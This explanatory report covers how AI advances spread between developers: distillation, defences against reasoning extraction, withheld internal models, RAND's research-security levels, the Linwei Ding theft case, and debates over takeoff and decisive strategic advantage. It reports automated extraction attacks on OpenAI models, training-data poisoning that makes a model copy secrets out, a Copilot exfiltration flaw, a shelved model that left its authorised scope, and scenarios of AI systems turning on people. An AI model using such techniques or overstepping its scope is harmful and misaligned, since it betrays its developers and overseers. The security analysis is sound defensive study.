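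A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was unlikely to be the primary reason they follow so quickly. She considers several other factors at least as important, including Chinese researchers' own innovations. She was relying on public information, and she spoke before Anthropic made its allegations about Alibaba and the agencies issued their advisory.

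The history of the gap gives her some support. Reading values off a chart of Epoch AI's index, SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing happened before the campaigns that the agencies describe or shortly after they began, and the gap then widened while they continued. This is weak evidence, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened even more without distillation.

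Chinese developers can also buy post-training data. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American data companies sell them roughly half a billion dollars' worth, including training environments, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of another model's answers. A sudden improvement in coding could therefore come from distillation, purchased environments or both, and a benchmark score wouldn't show which.

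The catch-up model shows how much this disagreement matters. The rival in the earlier example uses its own agents and is about four months behind the leader. If distillation provides a quarter of its catch-up rate and providers stop all distillation, the rival will be about five months behind after a year. If distillation provides three quarters, the rival will be about nine months behind after a year, and the lag will keep growing toward 16 months.

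If providers stop most distillation, we should learn something from the lags in 2027 about how much distillation matters. But the result may be hard to interpret, because the US government announced further restrictions on chip sales to China in November 2026, just as the defences improved.

### Defences

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. It also uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs. When it finds a coordinated campaign, it acts against the whole network of accounts, sometimes tens of thousands in a week.

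To test its defences, OpenAI had six AI models try to extract reasoning, adapting their approach to the replies. They recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports that the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

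A rival would presumably use whichever kind of attack worked better. To collect 10,000 traces, it would have needed about 18,500 attempts at a 54% success rate, but would need about 1.1 million at 0.9%, which would cost more and be much easier to notice. But OpenAI measured these rates itself, and the two models differ in more than their safeguards. A determined team might also find a method that six automated attackers missed.

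Anthropic claimed in October that new classifiers had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its own platform to a tenth of the previous level in some cases and less than a hundredth in others. It said they wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's document doesn't give an equivalent figure for its own defences. 日本時事新聞 explains that the protection causes other problems for some customers. If software edits the earlier part of a conversation with one of OpenAI's newest models, the model can lose its later reasoning. It then has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes makes the answer worse.

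The American agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could work, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate users.

OpenAI's new usage policy, in force since 20 November, forbids customers to use its models to create training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, judged in June that existing defences were insufficient. It describes a bill that would direct the US government to identify, punish and deter foreign companies that distil American models without permission. A House committee passed the bill unanimously in April.

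These measures protect hidden reasoning much more than visible answers, which every customer needs. As long as a company sells those answers, somebody can try to train on them, and the company could fully prevent this only by keeping the model off the market.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

Pure imitation makes it hard for a student to do better than its teacher, because training rewards the student for writing what the teacher would have written. The small Qwen student trained on R1's real traces scored 72% on MATH500, while R1 scored 92%. R1 is also vastly larger, so imitation wasn't the only limit on the student's score.

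A developer can get past this limit by being selective. If the teacher solves a hard problem in three attempts out of ten, the developer can keep only those three. The student then trains only on successful solutions and may solve such problems more often than the teacher does. A developer can also combine several teachers, using each in the area where it is strongest, and the American agencies say Chinese companies try to do this.

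A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically to teach other models. Its raw output taught students more than carefully edited traces from models orders of magnitude larger, and it could usefully teach students larger than itself. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Their reconstructions of R1's reasoning sometimes taught more than R1's real traces, which they think is because real traces contain dead ends.

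A student model can plausibly pass a more capable teacher in a narrow field. Lu notes that smaller models with stronger training often beat larger general-purpose ones in the field they were trained for. To pass the teacher in every field, the rival needs its own practice tasks, reinforcement learning and chips. Frontier Model Forum also lists the student's available compute among the factors that determine how capable it becomes. None of the six accused companies set a new record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and August 2026, although several of their models passed older American ones.

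The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could also stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Behaviour or research methods?

Distillation lets a rival shorten or skip some stages of training. It mostly copies what a model does and doesn't reveal how the leader built it. Toner similarly says that distillation mainly concerns training data and can't be used to steal a whole model. When the leader releases a better model, the rival has to collect answers again from the new model.

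This distinction blurs as models begin to do research themselves. An agent that plans experiments and fixes failed training runs produces examples of good research practice, and a rival could train its own agents on them. OpenAI's experiment suggests that such skills can carry over to tasks outside the training data. The student models were trained only on programming and defensive work, but at the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces became better at exploiting software flaws than the one trained on summaries.

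If research skill transfers in the same way, distillation would give a rival some of the leader's research speed as well as its results. Nobody seems to have measured this. Hidden reasoning might be especially valuable for research, because research tasks are long and exact traces helped most when the student had a large budget. But the rival would be training on work the leader's released model did for customers, without the logs of the leader's own experiments, which would stay inside the company.

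## What still leaks when the strongest model is kept inside the company?

If a company keeps its strongest model to itself, rivals can't train on that model's answers or study it as a product. But staff can still change jobs or talk too freely, and thieves can copy the company's files. Some of the gain also reaches rivals through weaker models that the company trains using the strongest one and then sells.

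Most models are kept inside the company for some time before release. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each tested and refined internally for months. Like Davidson, they expect companies to withhold more models as AI gets better at research.

### Which routes stay open

| Route | If the company sells its strongest model | If only its own staff use the model |
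|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's answers | Open to any customer | Closed, except for answers the company publishes |
| Clues from using the product | Open | Closed |
| Using the model for a rival's own research | Open unless the company refuses the rival | Closed |
| Knowing that a result is possible | Open from the release | Open once the company announces the result or someone talks |
| Papers | Open if the company publishes | The same |
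| Staff who change employer | Open | Open |
| Conversation | Open | Open |
| Theft of code, data and experiment logs | Open | Open |
| Theft of weights | Open | Open, and more tempting |
| Weaker models trained with its help | Open | Partly open |

Rivals are more tempted to steal the weights of a model kept inside the company because they can't get the model any other way. Delaney and Acharya point out that a thief who waits for the public release will always be some months behind, so a country or company that wants to reach the frontier has to steal the internal model soon after training.

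To explain the last row, suppose a company uses its internal model to write practice tasks and worked solutions, trains a smaller model on them and sells the smaller one. A rival can then distil the smaller model. Each step usually loses some skill. If each step kept half of the remaining advantage, the rival would end up with a quarter of the internal model's advantage. The rival still couldn't use the internal model in its own research.

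Withholding the strongest model slows a rival more if the rival was learning more from the leader's products. The rival in the earlier examples trails a leader working at twice ordinary speed by about four months. If half of its catch-up rate came from products and withholding removed that half, the rival would be about six and a half months behind after a year, and the lag would keep growing toward eight months. Nobody knows what share actually comes from products, and a leader that still sells weaker models wouldn't remove all of it.

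### Three models that companies held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. METR had evaluated an early version in March, so Anthropic had a working model at least a few weeks before the announcement. Outsiders learned that the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, but not how Anthropic had built it. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which took first place on Epoch AI's index. If Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, ordinary customers got that level of capability roughly two months after the partners did.

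OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September and said the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report told rivals that the model existed and had a safety problem, but this gave them little help in building a similar model. OpenAI kept its investment by using the base model for further training, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If the newer model came from the same base, customers and rivals got access to some of the shelved model's abilities about seven weeks after the report.

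On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. A claim OpenAI made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from the same model. So OpenAI had been using the model for at least several weeks, and probably longer, since the work took time.

Keeping a model internal normally stops rivals from seeing its answers, but these manuscripts are an exception. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step, so a rival could train on them with some confidence that they are correct. But there are only 722 finished papers, compared with 10,000 answers in a small distillation experiment, and finished proofs leave out the failed attempts. The manuscripts probably help rivals more by showing that an AI can do this kind of mathematics.

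In all three cases, the known delay was weeks or a few months, which fits the backlog of unreleased models METR found at Anthropic. These cases are weak evidence about the longest delays, though, because outsiders mostly hear about withheld models when the company chooses to mention them. OpenAI kept o1 secret for longer than a few months.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of how research secrets escape. It extends RAND's earlier work on protecting model weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a training method may exist in code, design documents, chat messages, whiteboard notes and the memory of everyone who worked on it, so guarding one copy achieves little.

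The most valuable ideas are often small, too. Participants in RAND's workshop said something like the Transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Someone pointing a camera through a window could photograph a diagram, but couldn't collect the billions of numbers in a large model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, of which 38 also threaten weights. They added six for insights:

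- learning secrets from former employees
- elicitation, which means steering an innocent-seeming conversation toward a secret
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less protected place.

The experts worried most about people, including employees who give something away without meaning to. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees.

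These are judgements from 20 experts, mostly in security, whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025. They don't measure how often secrets leak. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than how security affects research.

AI tools can also leak research. If a coding assistant can read a company's whole codebase, its suggestions may reveal a method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant, that let attackers extract code and passwords from private projects. For a company that automates its research, an agent that can read every team's experiments is likely to be more useful than one confined to a single project, but it also gives a thief a single place to find them all.

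### What protection costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection, each designed for a stronger attacker. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Intrusion detection, private test versions of AI tools | Minimal |
| 2 | A skilled individual with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Encrypted devices, informal need-to-know sharing, exit procedures | Minimal |
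| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million and several months, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 people with up to $10 million, a year and a state's help | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel rules, only locally run coding assistants | Likely to change how the company works |
| 5 | 1,000 people with up to $1 billion and several years | Vetted staff, no remote work, housing on site | Severe |

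The main recommendation is *compartmentalization*, or dividing secrets so that no one person can give away all of them. At level 2, teams avoid sharing sensitive work with people who don't need it. By level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. That would be especially hard for AI researchers, who often have to combine ideas from several areas.

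RAND doesn't tell companies which level to choose. The first two levels are ordinary good practice, and the researchers think companies could start on the third now. The top two may need government help, and special buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so a company has to start before it has something worth protecting at that level. In 2025, according to Delaney and Acharya, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2 of RAND's earlier scale for weights. That is far below what RAND thinks is needed against a capable state.

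The experts mostly agreed about the threats and the costs of the strictest measures, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. People with a background in intelligence considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against foreign states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were necessary.

The catch-up model can give a rough idea of when security is worth the slowdown it causes. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner considers measures that slow research by 10%. As before, the leader works at twice ordinary speed and the rival is 0.68 years of ordinary progress behind. If security slows the leader by 10%, it must cut the rival's catch-up rate by about 15% to keep the gap that wide. If it slows the leader by 30%, it must cut that rate by about 44%. Level 2 would probably meet this requirement easily, but Level 5 might not unless theft was a large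 part of how the rival kept up.

The result is worse for a company with an equally fast competitor that doesn't need its secrets. If the company alone slows by 10%, it ends up about two and a half weeks behind, even if it copies the competitor at the usual rate. This is why Aschenbrenner calls security a tragedy of the commons. All American developers might be better off if they all accepted the delay, but each has a reason to wait for the others to accept it first.

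He also finds reason for optimism in quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people at them told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage. In 2024 he estimated that thousands of people across the leading AI companies could see the most important secrets, but that only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough. If that is still roughly right, companies could restrict access considerably without hindering the work.

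### Stealing a finished model or the means to build one

Stolen weights give the thief a working model to run, train further or strip of its safeguards. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model.

A stolen insight has no effect until someone trains a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief who lacks these could still sell the insight to a company that has them. RAND's example of such an insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models much better at following instructions. Stealing it before publication wouldn't have given the thief a model to run, but they could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.

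If a secret method that doubles the efficiency of training leaks, a rival that spends $1 billion a year on training gains the equivalent of another $1 billion a year, while a group that spends $10 million gains only $10 million. The gain lasts until a better method replaces the leaked one. Stolen weights would give both the same model, although the richer rival could run more copies. A large competitor therefore has more to gain from insights than a small group, while the small group would probably prefer the weights.

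A thief has less need for the recipe if the stolen model can do research. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the recipe, but that stealing an automated researcher's weights could let a country that was far behind rapidly accelerate its own AI research. Even then, the thief would need enough chips to run the automated researchers and test their ideas.

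Outsiders have already gained access to both kinds of material. Delaney and Acharya report that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed their models. In July 2025, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Being able to query a model allows the kinds of leaks that keeping it internal is supposed to prevent, even without access to its weights.

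### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from a leading developer involved the systems used to train models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

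In 2023, while still at Google, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan. A document he circulated said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* also reports an allegation that he had an intern scan his badge to make it seem he was in the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, about nineteen months after the first upload and less than two weeks before he left.

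A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months. The restitution was nearly $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

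Both sides have appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports Ding's appeal, and the Justice Department is trying to restore the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three related companies. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

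The case is good evidence that one employee can remove a lot of material without much skill. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it still went on for months. RAND's level 3 includes software aimed at this sort of insider, which detects unusual behaviour and blocks confidential files from leaving.

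The Ding case is much weaker evidence that theft helps a rival catch up. Ding's lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the files and that many Google employees and contractors could see them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Infobae reports that only 105 of about 14,000 pages contained trade secrets, though other accounts of the trial give different figures. Zhisuan planned to build on Google's designs, but a new company would also have needed thousands of chips and people who could make them work together. Court cases also involve only the thieves who get caught, and a state's intelligence service would presumably be more careful than Ding was.

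### Why companies release their models anyway

The most obvious cost of withholding a model is lost sales. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion. If keeping a model internal lost a company $500 million a month (an invented figure), a six-month delay would cost as much as three such runs. The company would also have less money for chips, and secrecy can't make up for having fewer of them. But serving customers uses chips that the company's own agents could use, so a company short of chips loses less by withholding its model than the lost revenue suggests.

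A company that withholds a model also learns less about how it fails. Customers try a released model on tasks that its engineers would not think of, and their complaints can guide the next round of training. This matters less for AI research, because the company's own researchers are the most relevant users and can report problems directly. Losing this feedback is therefore a stronger reason to release a model meant for lawyers or doctors than one meant to speed up research.

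Staff may also object, since researchers who can't show outsiders their best work may find it harder to build a reputation. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic because publishing had become too hard. A possible compromise, as with OpenAI's manuscripts, is to publish what the model discovered and keep the model. That works well for mathematics, but it wouldn't work for a training method, because the method is what the company wants to hide.

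Competition is probably the main limit on withholding a model, because leads are usually short. Once a rival sells an equally good model, everyone can buy that level of capability, and the first company is giving up sales to protect very little. But if AI research gains compound and the leader gets a year ahead, it can withhold its best model for much longer without losing customers to a better one.

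A leading company can also relieve most of these pressures by selling a model somewhat weaker than the one its own agents use. It then earns revenue and collects customer complaints, while rivals can distil or pay to use only the weaker model.

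## Would a lead in automated research give one developer a decisive advantage?

A developer that pulls ahead by keeping its strongest model to itself would still need a very large lead to dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reserves the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a project able "to achieve complete world domination". Such a project might be too cautious or principled to use its advantage, or might try and fail.

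Before today's language models existed, people were already debating whether an AI project could gain a decisive advantage. Much of the debate depends on how easily improvements spread from one project to another.

### Can one project outgrow the world?

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" means an AI improving itself very quickly.

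Yudkowsky thought a tiny lead could be decisive. In one of his examples, a state runs simulated human researchers on chips one day before anyone else. If advanced nanotechnology already exists, the researchers might speed themselves up to 100,000 times human speed within an hour. At that speed, they would do about 270 years of thinking in a day, so no rival would have time to copy anything.

Hanson found this pace the hardest part to believe. It was far out of proportion to earlier growth, and it mattered because the time involved was "so much shorter than team lead times and reaction times". He also doubted that one group could manage alone. In *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he first wrote in 1999, he argued that futurists underestimate how much each part of the world relies on advances made elsewhere. A small group could take over only if it could keep advancing some area of technology through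 its own discoveries, and if that progress alone were enough. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and those start far ahead.

Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* that AI improvements are hard to trade. Two AIs that each form their own concept of an apple in effect think in different languages. In 2008, AI projects shared example data and a few algorithms, but hardly ever what their programs had learned. He concluded that an AI's improvements to itself, and the further gains built on them, would probably stay local.

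This argument now looks weak, because nearly all leading language models are Transformers, and a training method that works at one company has a good chance of working at another. Distillation also works between models with different internal languages, because the student learns from the teacher's text. Hanson's picture needs correcting too. The leading developers sell a product to each other's engineers but keep the methods behind it secret, though they still depend on outsiders for chips, electricity and money.

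In a comment on Hanson's post *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky described three ways the technology could behave:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody dominates, even if nobody shares.
- Progress is steeper. A project can pull ahead through compound growth if everyone keeps secrets, but sharing prevents this, because the front-runner then produces only a small part of the progress it uses.
- Progress contains sudden jumps or is naturally hard to share. One project can win even if the others cooperate, for example by following everyone's open research while it builds up private advantages.

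He thought that nanotechnology was probably steep but manageable through sharing, but that AI would let one project win regardless. The record so far doesn't support him on AI. Reasoning models were the closest thing to a sudden jump in recent years, and several rivals had their own within months. But people did most of the research in that period, so it is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of it.

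Hanson worried that if a powerful group expected a fight to the finish, it would stop sharing, and others might have to do the same. Where sharing is what keeps the leader in check, this secrecy would produce the single winner everyone feared. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another live debate in 2011 and further exchanges in 2014 and 2017, so neither man seems to have persuaded the other.

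### How long is the lead, and how long is the takeoff?

Bostrom compared the length of a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, a project a few weeks ahead would finish before the next one started. If the takeoff lasts decades, a lead of a few months would matter little, and several projects could go through the transition at the same time. For takeoffs lasting months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

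Past races between states give a rough idea of how long a lead typically lasts. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. The lags of three to seven months between AI developers are near the short end of this range.

A takeoff of hours now looks implausible. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out that compute is limited and that training a new leading model takes about three months. Even with very aggressive settings, a takeoff model gives a transition that takes months. On those numbers, the lead could last about as long as the takeoff, which is the case Bostrom left open.

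He thought the gap could widen once the leading system passed a "crossover", the point after which most of its improvement comes from the system itself rather than from people and the outside world. Publication, hiring, spying and reverse engineering all tend to narrow the gap.

Before the crossover, the leader would lose a lot by isolating itself because it still relies on ideas from elsewhere. Afterwards, it would lose much less, and its weights would be more valuable to a thief. No company seems to have reached this point by August 2026, when Anthropic said Claude led 26% of the company's research, with people still supervising.

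### Christiano's close competitors

In his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a single developer gaining a decisive advantage. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is mediocre at it. People will already be using the mediocre one and investing heavily in a better one. Progress should therefore be fairly continuous, and when one project reaches a new level, others should be only slightly behind.

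Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than today's growth.

His argument relies less on leaks than the others do. Rivals stay close because they do similar research and buy what others sell, and they would do both even if every company kept its secrets. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* offers a guess at why close competition would leave no single winner. The runners-up would have AI nearly as capable as the winner's, so they could resist somewhat effectively, and they would soon reach the winner's current level, though the winner would have moved further ahead by then.

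A lead in time is a bigger advantage when growth is faster. If output doubles every four years, an economy six months ahead of an otherwise identical one is 9% larger. If output doubles every year, it is 41% larger, and if output doubles every month, it is 64 times as large. Competitors only a few months apart would therefore be close in strength at the start of Christiano's takeoff, but perhaps not near its end.

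Yudkowsky has made a similar objection, that progress can look smooth on a graph without being smooth in its effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal. A few years later, the AI's IQ rises from 66 to 200. A rival one year behind would have an AI with an IQ of 66, so a leaked copy of the leader's model would matter a great deal even though the trend had been steady.

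Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He was sceptical that a company could do the same.

### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

The most detailed argument that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance that one project will be able to take over the world.

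He starts with military history. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He expresses this in Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He puts Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. One ship of a new type could sometimes have beaten a whole fleet of the old type.

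Thirty years of progress would take 3 years if progress ran 10 times faster, and 0.3 years if it ran 100 times faster. So a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive, and Kokotajlo considers leads of that length fairly normal in technology.

The leading project also doesn't have to do more research than everyone else combined. It can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones, while its rivals have the same public ideas and fewer private ones. In his model, the gap between first and second place therefore keeps growing.

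The outcome then depends on whether the hoard stays private. Kokotajlo assumes that leaks and spying won't speed up nearly as much as research, because the people, institutions and internet involved will be much the same. If ideas arrive 10 times faster and leaks happen only slightly more often, a project can get far ahead before its secrets escape. He cites the Soviet Union, which needed four years to copy the American bomb despite its spies. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

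He wasn't especially confident of this and wanted someone to study it in depth. The evidence since then is mixed. Hiring and notice periods run at human speed, as he expected. Distillation can start within a day of a release, but a leader can prevent this by not selling its best model, which is what Kokotajlo had in mind. The Soviet example is weaker than it looks because the four years include the time spent producing plutonium.

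Kokotajlo also overstates the lead in the scenario at the end of the post. The leading companies "go quiet" and a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At his range of 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. It reaches his 30-year threshold only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

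Kokotajlo considered the objection that weaker projects could form a coalition against the leader. He replied that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than trade, and that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. Christiano answered that a project that sells its technology can spend the income on developing more, so one that keeps its technology to itself would fall behind. Kokotajlo agreed that in a very fast boom, investors rich enough to fund the leader one year would be poor by comparison the next, but he argued that a government could tax the whole boom and spend the money on a secret project.

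### The mistake he found

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo restated the argument more carefully, then withdrew it. In that version, a project needs a lead of 0.3 to 3 years at the beginning and has to maintain it for a few years. Lost sales and spies tend to shorten the lead. But a project that hoards its innovations is the only one that can use them, a known leader attracts talent and investment, and a large company can lobby for rules that hold back its competitors. On balance, he had expected the lead to grow.

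He mistook a lead in ideas for a lead in time. Suppose each AI developer gains 10 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 30 that its nearest rival lacks, which puts it three years ahead. Then progress becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains 90 public ideas a year and finds 10 itself, while the rival gains the same 90 and finds 9. After a year the leader is 31 ideas ahead, but the rival can gain that many in under four months.

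At the old rate of progress, a 30-year lead would be a lead of 300 ideas. A leader gaining one extra idea a year would need well over two centuries to build it. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

He compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters the ramp three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. This represents every project keeping all its discoveries secret. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, so the distance grows only a little and the lead in seconds shrinks.

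Much therefore depends on how much of the progress happens inside one company. Kokotajlo's revised view was that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. To test this with the same example, suppose the leader finds 30% of its new ideas itself and the rival 9%, with the other 70% public. The leader would then need about 13 years to get 300 ideas ahead at ten times the old speed, or about 15 months at a hundred times.

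That assumes the leader's secrets never leak. If the rival copies fast enough to halve the gap every four months, the rate used in most of the earlier examples, the gap settles at about 105 ideas even at the hundredfold speed, roughly a third of the 300 the leader needs. The gap would reach 300 only if copying took more than a year to halve it. So Kokotajlo's revised claim is plausible only if takeoff is at the fast end of his range and the leader's secrets are much safer than they have been so far.

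A reader of the review objected that the ability to dominate may depend on a lead in ideas rather than time. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. It doesn't make his original argument work, since the leader in the example gains only one idea a year on its rival, but it means that a shrinking lag doesn't prove safety. He also agreed with another reader that leaks might not speed up as much as technology. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect he had missed, but he thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

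By then he was less interested in the concept of a decisive advantage than in points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. These don't require a single winner. In the scenario he found most plausible, many powerful AI systems turn against people at around the same time. Leaks between companies wouldn't protect against that, and might make it more likely by giving everyone similar systems.

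### A leader and a thief

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, and a Chinese developer called DeepCent starts using them. But DeepCent has fewer chips, and OpenBrain soon trains better models that China doesn't have.

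By the autumn, OpenBrain's agents make as much algorithmic progress each week as would ordinarily take about a year. The theft has sped up DeepCent, but it is still about two months behind. Though that lag is shorter than most of the measured ones, at OpenBrain's speed it amounts to more than eight years of ordinary progress.

The mechanism is sound, since a stolen model does lose value when the leader trains its successor. But the durations depend on the scenario's assumptions about how much each model speeds up research, and a reader who doubts those assumptions has little reason to accept the eight years. If thieves could take every new model soon after training, most of the leader's remaining lead would come from chips.

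In both of the story's endings, the American and Chinese AI systems strike a bargain, even though the American one is more capable. A side that is behind still has bargaining power if it could start a devastating war.

More recently, Kokotajlo and many co-authors proposed "AI 2040", a plan to delay superintelligence. According to Lawfare, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other to remove the pressure to race. This is close to Yudkowsky's case in which sharing stops anyone from pulling ahead, except that governments would arrange the sharing deliberately. The plan would work only if AI progress can be shared easily.

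### Software, chips and factories

An acceleration confined to software would concentrate power the most. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chips. They expect the loops to start in that order, each adding to the earlier ones, which gives three kinds of "intelligence explosion".

| Where AI drives the progress | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it |
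|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Training new models (about 3 months) | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Software and chip design | Producing enough of the new chips (many months) | About 75% | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Building new factories (years) | About 90% | Many countries and industries, probably including China and the Gulf states |

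The percentages are rough judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, but the general point about power doesn't depend on the percentages. A company can run the software loop inside its own data centres, while the other two loops need the cooperation of suppliers whose machines and skills it doesn't own.

Leaks matter most in a software explosion, which is also where power would be most concentrated. A rival with enough chips could keep up by obtaining the leader's algorithms or weights. If everything leaked at once, the advantage would pass to whichever company owned the most chips, which might still be the original leader. In the slower kinds of explosion, a stolen design would be of limited use without factories, but the rival would have years to build them.

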